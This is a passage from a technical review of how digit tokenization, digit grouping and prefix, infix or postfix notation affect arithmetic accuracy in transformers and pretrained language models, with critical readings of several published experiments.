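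The method works because a network is often right on problems slightly longer than those it has trained on. This is weaker length generalization than going from 20 digits to 100 in one step, because the network trains on long numbers along the way. However, no outside source gives it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. The notation, architecture and position scheme stay the same, so even a standard transformer can learn to match digits in long numbers if their length grows gradually.

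Multiplication was harder. Mistakes in the network's own answers built up from round to round, and training failed until Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues filtered out suspect answers, for example by removing those that were too short or by taking a majority vote.

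## Grouping digits into tokens

Index hints and place-value positions mark individual digits, so they need a tokenizer that makes each digit a token. Many large language models instead put up to three digits in one token. This produces a shorter token sequence that takes less compute to process, but the model then has to learn which digits each token contains.

### How tokenizers split numbers

Early language models tokenized numbers in the same way as other text. Their tokenizers used byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. Common numbers, such as recent years, got their own tokens, and the tokenizers split other numbers irregularly. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose tokenizer splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250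 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. A model has to learn how to add numbers split in each of these ways.

Most later tokenizers split all numbers of the same length in the same way:

| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |
| Groups of three from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1 234 567 | Claude 3 |

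In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) checked the published vocabularies of many models. They found single-digit tokens in families including Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and multi-digit tokens in Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that OpenAI's latest open models also have a token for every string of one, two or three digits.

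Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer, but Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, worked out how Claude 3 splits numbers by asking it to copy 1000 while limiting the number of output tokens. When the limit was one token too low, the model wrote only "1", so the tokens must have been 1 and 000. A tokenizer that groups from the left would have produced "100" first. Later Claude models may use a different scheme.

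Grouping from the right puts the breaks where people put commas. Each token then has a fixed place value, so the number is in effect written in base 1000. With grouping from the left, the last token can hold one, two or three digits, and the place value of every earlier token depends on the length of the number. This misaligns numbers of different lengths:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
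|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123 456 7 | 1 234 567 |
| 45678 | 456 78 | 45 678 |
| Sum: 1280245 | 128 024 5 | 1 280 245 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, a model can add 1,234,567 and 45,678 one group at a time. It adds 567 and 678 to get 1245, writes 245 and carries 1, then adds 234, 45 and the carried 1 to get 280. When digits are grouped from the left, the token 456 occurs in both numbers but stands for 4,560 in the first and 45,600 in the second. To write 128, the first token of the answer, the model has to add 123, the 4 from the second number's 456, and a carry.

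When digits are grouped from the left, two numbers of equal length can still be misaligned with their sum. *From Digits to Decisions*, a blog post by the AI company Hugging Face, uses the example 3789 + 8791 = 12580. Grouping in threes from the left splits the inputs into 378 9 and 879 1, and the answer into 125 80. The tens digit is in the first token of each input but in the second token of the answer.

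### Forcing groups from the right

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect of misalignment in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They couldn't change the tokenizer, so they inserted commas into the numbers. These models have no token that combines a comma with digits, so the tokenizer has to split 8,302,080 at the commas. The models added seven- to nine-digit numbers after seeing eight solved examples. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

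Commas seem to have helped by changing the direction of the grouping. GPT-3.5 did about as well with # or $ in their place, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on commas being common in human text. Separators also add tokens, which gives the model more forward passes before it finishes its answer, but separators that kept the groups starting from the left did not help and often reduced accuracy.

When numbers were written without commas, most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred on problems where the sum had more digits than either input, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. It got only 8.25% of these problems right. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits, which make up the first output token, were correct, and the fourth digit, which starts the second token, was wrong.

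When the sum had as many digits as one of the inputs, GPT-3.5 answered 844 of 900 problems (94%) correctly. In two-thirds of these problems, the inputs had different lengths, so their tokens did not line up. GPT-3.5 could evidently handle this misalignment when the digit groups in the answer matched those in one of the inputs.

The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy, but nearly all the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of an output token. A carry from the next token would change this digit, so the model had probably mispredicted a carry it had not yet reached. This is the lookahead problem of leading-digit-first order, but it occurs once per token instead of once per digit.

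Buckley repeated the test in mid-2024 with newer models and 300 problems for each:

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, scored 99% without commas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100%. The Claude models differ from the others in many ways besides their tokenizer, so the comparison within each model is better evidence. The gap was generally smaller in stronger models. Singh and Strouse had also found a smaller gap in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and suggested that larger models can better overcome a poor grouping.

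Without adding separators, Hugging Face modified the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B to group digits from the right, and left the model itself unchanged. Average accuracy on addition rose from 69.9% to 79.1%, although the model had trained on numbers grouped from the left. When Hugging Face switched the same model to single digits, accuracy dropped sharply beyond a few digits. A trained model can therefore benefit from a better alignment of familiar tokens, but it can't necessarily use a scheme very different from the one it was trained with.

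Buckley expected all future models to group digits from the right. GPT-5's tokenizer still groups them from the left.

### Training with one, two or three digits per token

Tests on finished models can't show which scheme is easiest to learn, because each model already has experience with its own. Hugging Face therefore trained models with about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code, changing the tokenizer. The models then solved arithmetic problems after seeing five examples:

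| Digits in the problem | Byte pair encoding | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Grouping digits from the right worked slightly better than grouping them from the left, and single-digit tokens worked much better than either on longer numbers. The comparison with single digits is less controlled, because Hugging Face gave models with larger vocabularies fewer layers to keep the total number of parameters about equal. The tokenizers' results differed less on word problems.

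Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, treated the number of digits per token as a choice of base. They compared bases 10, 100 and 1000, grouping digits from the right so misalignment did not affect the comparison. They used the Pythia architecture in five sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and training sets of about 8,000 to 524,000 problems with numbers of up to ten digits.

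When the models learned addition from scratch, base 10 needed the fewest examples to reach a given accuracy at every model size, although the gap closed when there were enough examples for accuracy to level off. In multiplication, exact answers were so rare that the researchers scored how closely each answer resembled the correct one. Base 10 again did best, and its lead grew with more data.

They attribute this to how often each token appears in training. In their data, each base 10 token occurred at least ten times as often as a typical token in base 100 or 1000. The difference is even larger for pairs of tokens. When adding one column, there are 100 possible pairs of digits in base 10 and a million in base 1000. A ten-digit number has four tokens in base 1000, so 8,000 problems can cover at most about 3% of these pairs. To add the remaining pairs, the model has to learn regularities among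 the tokens.

Base 1000 makes carries easier. Two random three-digit groups sum to 999 once in a thousand times, while two random digits sum to 9 once in ten, so long carry chains between tokens are much rarer. In these experiments, that did not make up for the harder addition within each column.

When Zhou, Wang and colleagues started from Pythia models already trained on ordinary text, the gap narrowed and the three bases gave similar results for addition. Base 10 did at least as well as the larger bases, even though pretraining should have favoured those because Pythia's own tokenizer has multi-digit tokens. The researchers did not tune the training settings thoroughly for each base, and some runs were unstable, so small differences mean little.

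The fine-tuned models also had trouble with longer numbers. One base 1000 model was 90% accurate when it added an 11-digit number to a number of up to eight digits, though it was trained on numbers of at most ten digits. Eleven digits still fit into four tokens, but accuracy fell to zero when a number needed a fifth. The models often ignored the extra token and added the rest as if it were the whole number. One base 10 model gave 83186863480 + 3 as 8318686351, which is the first ten digits plus 3.

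In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for single digits. They trained models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters on addition and multiplication, splitting numbers from the right into tokens of one, two or three digits. Performance with two- and three-digit tokens improved with model size but never clearly exceeded performance with single digits. Single digits also gave the best results on numbers longer than those in training. But when they changed the tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tuned the model, its performance dropped substantially.

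Other attempts to change tokenizers have also had mixed results. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compares byte pair encoding with three alternatives, including one that controls how digits are grouped. None gave a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than byte pair encoding.

A token can hold many digits without making arithmetic harder if its vector encodes the number's value. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) introduces BitTokens, which represent a whole number by the bits of its binary floating-point form. In one comparison with single-digit tokens, BitTokens raised the score for multiplication from 0.80 to 0.99 and for division from 0.55 to 0.98, with no change for addition. They lowered the score for finding the mean of several numbers from 0.78 to 0.38. With ordinary tokens, very large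 groups can keep a network from finding any regularities. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks learning six-digit addition developed regular internal features for numbers when they used three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

### Input tokens and output tokens

All these comparisons changed the tokens in the question and the answer together. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the answer's tokens are what matter. A model has one forward pass for each token it writes. With single-digit tokens, it can answer 347 + 231 in three passes, one for each digit of 578. If 578 is one token, the model has to work out all three digits in a single pass.

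A random guess has a 1 in 1000 chance of being completely right whether the three-digit answer is one token or three. But the model gets separate feedback on each digit during training only if each digit is its own token. With one token for the whole answer, it gets the same kind of correction for answering 579 as for answering 123, even though 579 was nearly right.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), had already argued that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 learn different tasks for this reason. But each of those models uses the same tokenizer for questions and answers, so the two effects can't be separated. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers in which they could choose the input and output tokens independently. This gave four combinations:

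| Input | Output | What the network reads and writes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = 5 7 8 |
| Digits | Whole number | 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = 578 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 347 + 231 = 5 7 8 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 347 + 231 = 578 |

The networks had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and they trained on sums of up to 999. In the main experiment, Baeumel and colleagues reversed the digits, so that a network writing single digits never needed lookahead. For each combination, they trained 180 networks, using 18 different training setups with ten random starting points each.

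Training curves from Baeumel and colleagues support the claim about output tokens. At the settings they chose for the comparison, networks that used digits for both input and output learned quickly and reached full accuracy from every starting point. Networks that used whole numbers for both learned unreliably and were much less accurate. Baeumel and colleagues report that each mixed network behaved like the unmixed network with the same output tokens, and conclude that the choice of input tokens made little difference.

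The accuracies of their best networks do not fit this conclusion. They selected five networks from each combination for further study and tested them on 500 problems left out of training:

| Input | Output | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

The scores depend on the input format as well as the output format. The two combinations that output whole numbers differ by almost 14 percentage points, and changing the input from whole numbers to digits helped as much as changing the output. Networks did well with digits in the input, the output, or both, and did much worse only with whole numbers in both.

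This pattern makes sense if the main difficulty is learning which digits the tokens contain. Digits in the input give the network this information directly. With digits in the output, the network can learn from the feedback on each digit, for example, that 347 and 357 have the same units digit, because adding the same number to either gives the same last digit. When both sides use whole-number tokens, the network has to work out the digits from about half a million possible sums of arbitrary symbols.

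The selection of networks could explain why the curves and the accuracies don't match. The curves all use a learning rate (how much each training step changes the network) of 0.0001, while the ten networks selected from the mixed combinations all used 0.001. Writing a whole number might therefore make training slower or more sensitive to its settings without preventing a well-tuned network from learning. The best five of 180 networks are also a poor guide to a typical network, and because they were chosen for high test accuracy, their scores are higher than they would be on new problems.

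The networks that used whole numbers throughout provide a rough check on how much such choices matter. For them, reversing the digits only changes which token stands for which number, so the task is the same in either order. Yet the selected networks averaged 85.3% with reversed digits and about 90% with ordinary ones. Random starting points, training settings and selection alone can therefore produce differences of around five points, but the 14-point gap is harder to explain this way.

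With ordinary digit order, the results differ more clearly by output format. The selected networks that output digits all reached 100%, whatever their input format. Those that output a whole number averaged about 96% with digits as input and 90% with whole numbers as input. The choice of output tokens probably matters, but some of these differences are close to the five percentage points that chance can explain.

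### What the networks compute before they answer

Baeumel and colleagues also used linear probes to test which digits of the answer a network had computed by the equals sign. With reversed digits, networks that wrote the whole number at once contained information about all three digits by the last layer. Networks that wrote one digit at a time contained clear information only about the units digit, which they were about to write.

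A network about to write 578 as one token unsurprisingly contains information about all its digits, since the output comes directly from the vector being probed. The result for networks that write one digit at a time is more informative, because it suggests that they don't calculate later digits early when they don't need to. A probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read, but a more flexible type of probe gave broadly the same result.

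Ordinary order requires lookahead, although the network still gets feedback only on the digit it writes. The probes then found more information about later digits:

| Networks that write digits | Digit probed | Probe accuracy, units first | Probe accuracy, leading digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits as input | Second to be written | 11% | 29% |
| Digits as input | Third to be written | 10% | 13% |
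| Whole numbers as input | Second to be written | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers as input | Third to be written | 18% | 56% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that networks compute later digits when the current one depends on them, even though training doesn't directly reward this. The low score for networks with digits as input is compatible with their perfect answers, because a network needs only the carry, not the next digit. The table also shows that networks that wrote the same tokens contained much more information about later digits when they read whole numbers.

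### Larger models and published comparisons

An experiment by Singh and Strouse also suggests that the input matters. When GPT-3.5 received a problem without commas and first repeated the whole problem with them, it did almost as well as if the commas had been there from the start. Accuracy did not improve nearly as much when it added commas only to its answer, perhaps because the grouping of the answer then no longer matched that of the inputs.

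Other evidence suggests that trained models can handle text split in unfamiliar ways. *Broken Tokens?* reports that language models trained to follow instructions kept up to 90.8% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when given text one character at a time, although they were not trained on text split this way. These benchmarks cover much more than arithmetic, so the result doesn't show whether exact calculation is as robust.

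The experiment by Baeumel and colleagues is the only one here that separates input from output during training, and it is very small. Only about 500,000 sums of the kind they used exist, and each network trained on about 51 million examples, so it saw most problems many times. The results therefore show how easily small networks learn a task with plentiful data, not how many different examples they need. A large language model also has far more parameters and can learn about number tokens from other text.

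The choice of tokenizer can distort comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers, while 83 (69%) compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without noting the difference. Of the remaining papers, 20 tested only one type of model, and six included at least one model whose tokenizer was not public.

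In such a comparison, a model may score higher partly because its tokens make the task easier. The survey can't show how often this changed a paper's conclusions, and Baeumel and colleagues note that the effect may sometimes be negligible. Their experiment also covers only models that answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its working can split a number into digits before it calculates.

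## Prefix, infix and postfix expressions

Base, digit order and tokenization all concern how to write a single number. A formula also contains operators, and prefix, infix and postfix notation differ in where they put the operators. Researchers have found large gaps in performance between some of these notations and almost none between others, but most of the comparisons also changed something besides operator position.

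### From a tree to a sequence

All three notations come from walking through the same expression tree, taking the left branch of each operator before the right one. They differ in whether the operator comes before, between or after its branches. For 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the numbers appear in the order 2, 3, 5, 2 in all three notations, and only the positions of the operators change.

Prefix can do without brackets because a reader can keep count of the operands that are still missing. The count starts at 1, because the whole expression is missing. A number fills one gap and lowers the count by 1. An operator with two operands fills one gap and opens two, which raises the count by 1. If symbol i takes a(i) operands, and a number takes none, the count after n symbols is

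missing(n) = 1 + Σ (a(i) − 1).

The expression is complete when the count first reaches zero:

| Symbol | + | 2 | × | 3 | + | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operands still missing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The string + 2 × 3 ends with a count of 1, so it lacks an operand. Lample and Charton use it as an example of an invalid answer. Their networks almost never produced such strings, although nothing in the procedure prevented it. Lample and Charton also kept a similar count when generating random expressions for training, to track how many places in a half-built tree were still empty.

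The count also shows where a prefix expression ends. It doesn't show this for postfix, since 5 2 + is complete but could also be the start of 5 2 + 3 ×. Infix is the same, since 5 + 2 could continue with another plus sign.

Counting fails if a symbol can take different numbers of operands. If the minus sign can mean either subtraction or negation, then − − 5 2 could mean −(5 − 2), which is −3, or (−5) − 2, which is −7. Lample and Charton avoid this by writing −x as −1 times x. They also had to choose a tree for sums such as 2 + 3 + 5, which could be + 2 + 3 5 or + + 2 3 5 in prefix, and they chose the first. Infix notation can leave the grouping unspecified because it doesn't affect the value.

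An expression with n two-operand operators takes 2n + 1 symbols in prefix or postfix. Infix uses the same symbols plus up to 2(n − 1) brackets. An expression with three operators therefore takes seven symbols in prefix or postfix and up to eleven in infix.

### Evaluating an expression and writing one

To evaluate a postfix expression, a reader can keep the values so far on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. For 2 3 5 2 + × +, the steps are:

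| Symbol read | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 2 |
| + | 2, 3, 7 |
| × | 2, 21 |
| + | 23 |

The stack grows to four numbers because the tree branches to the right, so the 2 and the 3 have to stay on the stack until the inner sum is finished. Swapping the operands gives (5 + 2) × 3 + 2, or 5 2 + 3 × 2 + in postfix, which also equals 23 but never puts more than two numbers on the stack. How much a reader has to remember depends on the shape of the tree as well as on the notation.

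Someone reading a prefix expression from left to right has to remember each operator until they reach its operands. A transformer doesn't need a stack to read prefix or postfix, because attention gives it access to all earlier tokens. But it still has to work out which operands belong to which operator, and it can't calculate an outer operation before the inner ones. This chain of dependent steps is equally long in all three notations, so it isn't obvious that postfix should be easier for a transformer to read.

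The notations differ more clearly when a network has to write an expression. In prefix, it must choose the main operator before writing either operand, in infix after writing the left one, and in postfix after writing both. Infix can also require lookahead for brackets. To write (5 + 2) × 3, the network has to open the bracket before it reaches the multiplication that makes the bracket necessary. Postfix still requires planning, since the network has to choose the first number before writing the rest of the expression.

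How much lookahead a network needs to write an operator first also depends on the problem. To write a sum leading digit first, the network always has to work out the carries in advance. But when a question makes the main operation obvious from the start, the network needs little lookahead to write the operator first.

### Integration in prefix notation

Lample and Charton wanted to use ordinary transformers, which produce sequences, because networks that produce trees directly were more complicated and much slower. They therefore needed a way to convert trees into sequences and back. Prefix notation is short and gives exactly one sequence for each tree.

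They trained transformers with six layers on functions with up to 15 operators, using 20 to 40 million examples of each kind of problem. For one of their integration datasets, they generated random functions and differentiated them, so that each derivative became a problem and the original function its solution. They compared the networks with Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, on 500 problems of each type, giving Mathematica 30 seconds per problem. The integration problems all came from this differentiation method:

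| Problem | Network, one answer | Network, 50 answers | Mathematica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 98.4% | 99.6% | 84.0% |
| First-order differential equations | 81.2% | 97.0% | 77.2% |
| Second-order differential equations | 40.8% | 81.0% | 61.6% |

The middle column counts a problem as solved if any of the network's 50 most promising answers is right. This is a reasonable test because a program can check an integral by differentiating it. The answers can also have different main operators, so part of the large gain on second-order equations might come from not choosing a single operator at the start, but there is no postfix version for comparison.

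Lample and Charton trained their networks only on prefix expressions. They converted problems to infix just to pass them to Mathematica and two other programs. Their results show that prefix works well for integration, but not that it works better than infix.

Even with the same notation, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training examples. A network trained on derivatives of random functions solved 99.7% of new problems of that kind when allowed 50 answers per problem, but only 27.5% of problems made by generating random functions and having an algebra program integrate them.

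Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, suspected that prefix notation makes an expression's structure harder for networks to learn because it can place an operator far from one of its operands. For example, (a + b) × c becomes × + a b c, with the multiplication sign far from the c. Postfix has the same problem with c × (a + b), which becomes c a b + ×.

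They built 12,122 pairs of functions and integrals, used 2,425 for testing, and trained four transformers and four LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Two models of each type used prefix for both the problem and the answer, while the other two received the problem in postfix and wrote the answer in prefix. The models also differed in whether they processed single symbols or groups of three, each made up of an operator and its two branches.

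Among the LSTMs that processed single symbols, the one that used prefix throughout got 98.80% of the test integrals right (29 mistakes), and the one with postfix input got 97.98% (49 mistakes). Kubota and colleagues suggest that using different notations for input and output gave the network two sets of rules to learn. The corresponding transformer with prefix throughout scored 97.48%, so changing the type of network made a larger difference than changing the input notation. Each score comes from a single selected model, and different random starting parameters might account for some of these gaps.

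The models failed on different problems. Counting a problem as solved when any of the eight models gets it right raises the score to 99.79%, leaving five unsolved. All eight wrote their answers in prefix, so the experiment can't show whether choosing operators later makes integrals easier to write. It also didn't include infix.

### Word problems in all three notations

Griffith and Kalita (2021), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems with Transformers and Preprocessing of Problem Text*, compared all three notations. For each notation, they trained separate small transformers from scratch to turn a word problem into an expression. In one example, Adam buys 13 tickets at a fair for 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride. The problem asks how much he spent on the ride, and the correct expression is (13 − 4) × 9. They replaced the numbers with tags so that the networks wouldn't have to learn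 rare numbers.

They used four collections of problems, with 95% of each for training and the rest for testing. These are the average scores over the four collections and three repetitions:

| Network | Prefix | Postfix | Infix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 86.2% | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| 2 layers | 86.3% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 4 layers | 86.3% | 80.8% | 67.3% |

Prefix and postfix were less than a point apart in the two smaller networks, while infix was about 16 points behind. Griffith and Kalita attribute this to brackets, which a network has to place correctly and balance. The results for the separate collections don't fit this explanation very well. For the two-layer networks, they were:

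| Collection | Prefix | Postfix | Infix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, some with irrelevant numbers | 71.9% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Two-step problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 76.7% |
| One-step problems | 94.1% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
| Large mixed collection | 84.7% | 83.1% | 61.5% |

The gap is widest on one-step problems, where an answer such as 256 / 32 needs no brackets. Brackets could still cause the gap if the training expressions contained unnecessary ones. A network would have had to reproduce them, because Griffith and Kalita counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

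Lookahead doesn't explain the pattern either. Models did almost equally well with prefix and postfix, although the operator comes first in prefix and last in postfix. If choosing the operator early were the main difficulty, they would have done worst with prefix, and results with infix would have fallen between those with prefix and postfix.

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which could join neighbouring characters into larger tokens. In the paper's examples, postfix expressions have spaces between the symbols and infix expressions don't. If the training data was formatted the same way, the tokenizer may have split infix expressions less regularly, much as it does with long numbers.

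The test sets were also small. The addition and subtraction collection has 395 problems, so each test used about 20. The five-point gap between prefix and postfix amounts to about three answers over the three repetitions. The infix gaps on the other collections are too large to dismiss this way, but other changes to the text had effects of similar size. When Griffith and Kalita reduced the words in the questions to their dictionary forms, the average score of the two-layer postfix network fell from 87.2% to 74.7%. When they tagged only the numbers that seemed relevant to the question, it rose to 94.0%.

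### Choosing an operator before its operands

A more direct test of lookahead comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 8, 3, 8 and 3 and a target of 24, one solution is

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

Someone writing this from left to right has to write the first 8 and the division sign before the part that makes the division useful. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) call this the lookahead bottleneck in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used reinforcement learning to train pretrained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Almost all of the reward was for a correct answer, and the rest was for correct formatting.

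They then sorted the models' answers by the shape of the expression. Addition and multiplication allow the longer operand to come first, so only subtraction and division can force it to the right. For four-number expressions whose main operator is division, these are the shares of answers that were correct:

| Shape | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
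| Two numbers ÷ two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| One number ÷ three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

All the models did best when the two sides were equally long. The smallest model was 16 points worse with the long side on the right than on the left, but the larger models showed almost no difference. For subtraction, the smallest model was eight points worse with the long side on the right, while the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better that way.

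Park and colleagues reasoned that prefix should remove the difference between left and right, because it puts the operator before both operands. They retrained the 3-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles but asked it to write functions, so that the solution above becomes

div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))).

The gap between the two shapes then "mostly disappears", and balanced expressions remain the easiest. This fits the lookahead explanation but supports it only weakly. The 3-billion-parameter model's gap in infix was only one or two points by the end of training, so there was little to remove, although the gap may have been larger earlier. Scores for the same shape also varied by up to 12 points between runs.

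Even if prefix closes the gap, it may not make the task easier. By the researchers' reasoning, prefix adds lookahead to expressions with the long side on the left and removes none from expressions with the long side on the right. The two shapes could become equally hard because the easier one gets harder. The models also wrote out their reasoning before the final answer, so they could find a solution first and then write it in the required notation.

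Another of their experiments suggests that the difficulty of lookahead depends on how the model is trained. They trained the smallest model on correct infix solutions instead of letting it search for its own. On four-number puzzles, the order of difficulty reversed, and expressions with the long side on the right became the easiest and balanced ones the hardest. On five-number puzzles, which were not in the training data, the order was closer to the original. Park and colleagues conclude that the original order comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the puzzle itself. A model that explores must produce the whole expression before it earns the reward, which may be why lookahead matters more in reinforcement learning.

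### Reading prefix, JSON and prose

Pretrained models can also be tested on how well they read different notations. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had one model turn an arithmetic expression with two to eight operators into a word problem, and another recover the expression from it. For comparison, they also had the second model convert the expression to infix from each of two exact formats. One was the S-expression, a bracketed prefix notation from the programming language Lisp, in which (A + B) × C becomes (* (+ A B) C). The other was JSON, a common data format, with labels for the operator and the left and right operands.

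| Model | S-expressions | JSON | Word problems written by four leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% | 63.2% | 35–49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 75.9% | 39–52% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 88% | about 88% | 52–70% |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 38 points higher with JSON than with S-expressions, but the largest model scored the same with both. Both formats put the operator before its operands, so operator position can't explain the gap. Suau and colleagues write that the gap "likely reflects pretraining exposure", because models see far more JSON than S-expressions in training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. JSON also labels the left and right operands, which might help a smaller model even if it had seen both formats equally often.

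The word problem scores are harder to interpret because a word problem can describe the wrong expression. Across all pairs of models, at least 73.6% of failures began with the model that wrote the problem, so the lower scores for prose can't be explained only by prose being harder to read.

The shape of the tree mattered here too. Suau and colleagues counted the operators whose right operand is itself a calculation. There are two in 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) and none in (5 + 2) × 3 + 2. Among trees of the same depth, accuracy fell as this count rose, with an average rank correlation of −0.48. Long right-hand operands were difficult in Countdown as well, although in this task the first model already had the complete expression and didn't have to search for it.

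Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare prefix and postfix as input in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They gave Qwen3-32B 100 questions about logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates, each written in 15 formats. The model had to say how many outputs would change if one input changed. It was right 93.75% of the time with Lisp-style prefix, 88.75% with ordinary language and 71.25% with postfix. The best format, which scored 100%, named each gate and used that name in later steps.

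The researchers suggest that Lisp notation did well because it follows the flow of signals through the circuit. But postfix follows that flow more closely, since it lists each gate's inputs before the gate itself, and it did 22.5 points worse. Postfix is also easy to evaluate with a stack, but this evidently didn't help the model much. Lisp notation might have done better because its brackets mark where each part begins and ends, which may help a model read a long expression even though the brackets are unnecessary in principle. Another possible reason is that postfix is rarer in the model's training text.

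### How large the effects are

Some of these gaps are as large as those that come from changing the base or the order of the digits, but the gap between prefix and postfix is small in the networks trained from scratch:

| What changed | Task | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GCD, uniform training numbers | 61.3% (base 31) | 94.7% (base 30) |
| Base | Long Collatz step | 25% (base 3) | 99.7% (base 24) |
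| Digit order | Multiplication with 20-digit answers | 9.7% (leading digit first) | 98.2% (units first) |
| Input notation | Integration, LSTM | 97.98% (postfix) | 98.80% (prefix) |
| Output notation | Word problems, two layers | 86.3% (prefix) | 87.2% (postfix) |
| Output notation | Word problems, two layers | 70.5% (infix) | 87.2% (postfix) |
| Input notation | Logic circuits, pretrained model | 71.25% (postfix) | 93.75% (Lisp-style prefix) |

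The percentages come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the relative size of the effects. The evidence is also much stronger for base and digit order than for expression notation. Researchers could predict from the arithmetic which bases would be easy and then confirm the prediction, whereas the large gaps between expression notations all have several possible causes.

None of these six studies trained the same transformer to integrate in both prefix and infix, or had one write its integrals in postfix. None measured how many training examples each notation requires, or whether notation affects how well networks trained on short expressions handle longer ones. The infix gap in word problems would be the easiest to investigate further. Giving every symbol its own token would rule out the tokenizer as a cause, and adding unnecessary brackets to prefix and postfix would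 show how much of the gap comes from brackets alone.

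## Pretrained language models and their familiarity with human notation

Language models train on text with far more decimal numbers than binary ones, far more infix formulas than postfix ones, and almost no numbers with reversed digits. This makes it hard to use a pretrained model to find out which notation is easier. If the model does better with ordinary numbers, the notation may suit the task, or the model may just have trained on it more. A pretrained model can even do worse with a notation that is easier in itself. For example, reversing the answer's digits helped small networks learn subtraction from scratch but made GPT-3 worse at it. More training on JSON may also explain why smaller Qwen3 models read it better than S-expressions.

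One way to isolate familiarity is to change only the shapes of the digits, keeping the base, digit order and carries the same. To an untrained network, 7 and the Hindi digit ७ are equally arbitrary, because both start out as random vectors. If a pretrained model does worse with ७, the reason must be its earlier training or its tokenizer.

### The same digits in another script

*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, using numbers of up to eight digits. Each problem appeared in the familiar Hindu-Arabic digits and in 20 other scripts. The models had to reply with only the answer, in the same script as the question. Switching to another script lowered the accuracy of the four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) by about 66–87% on average. The five smaller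 models did so badly that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

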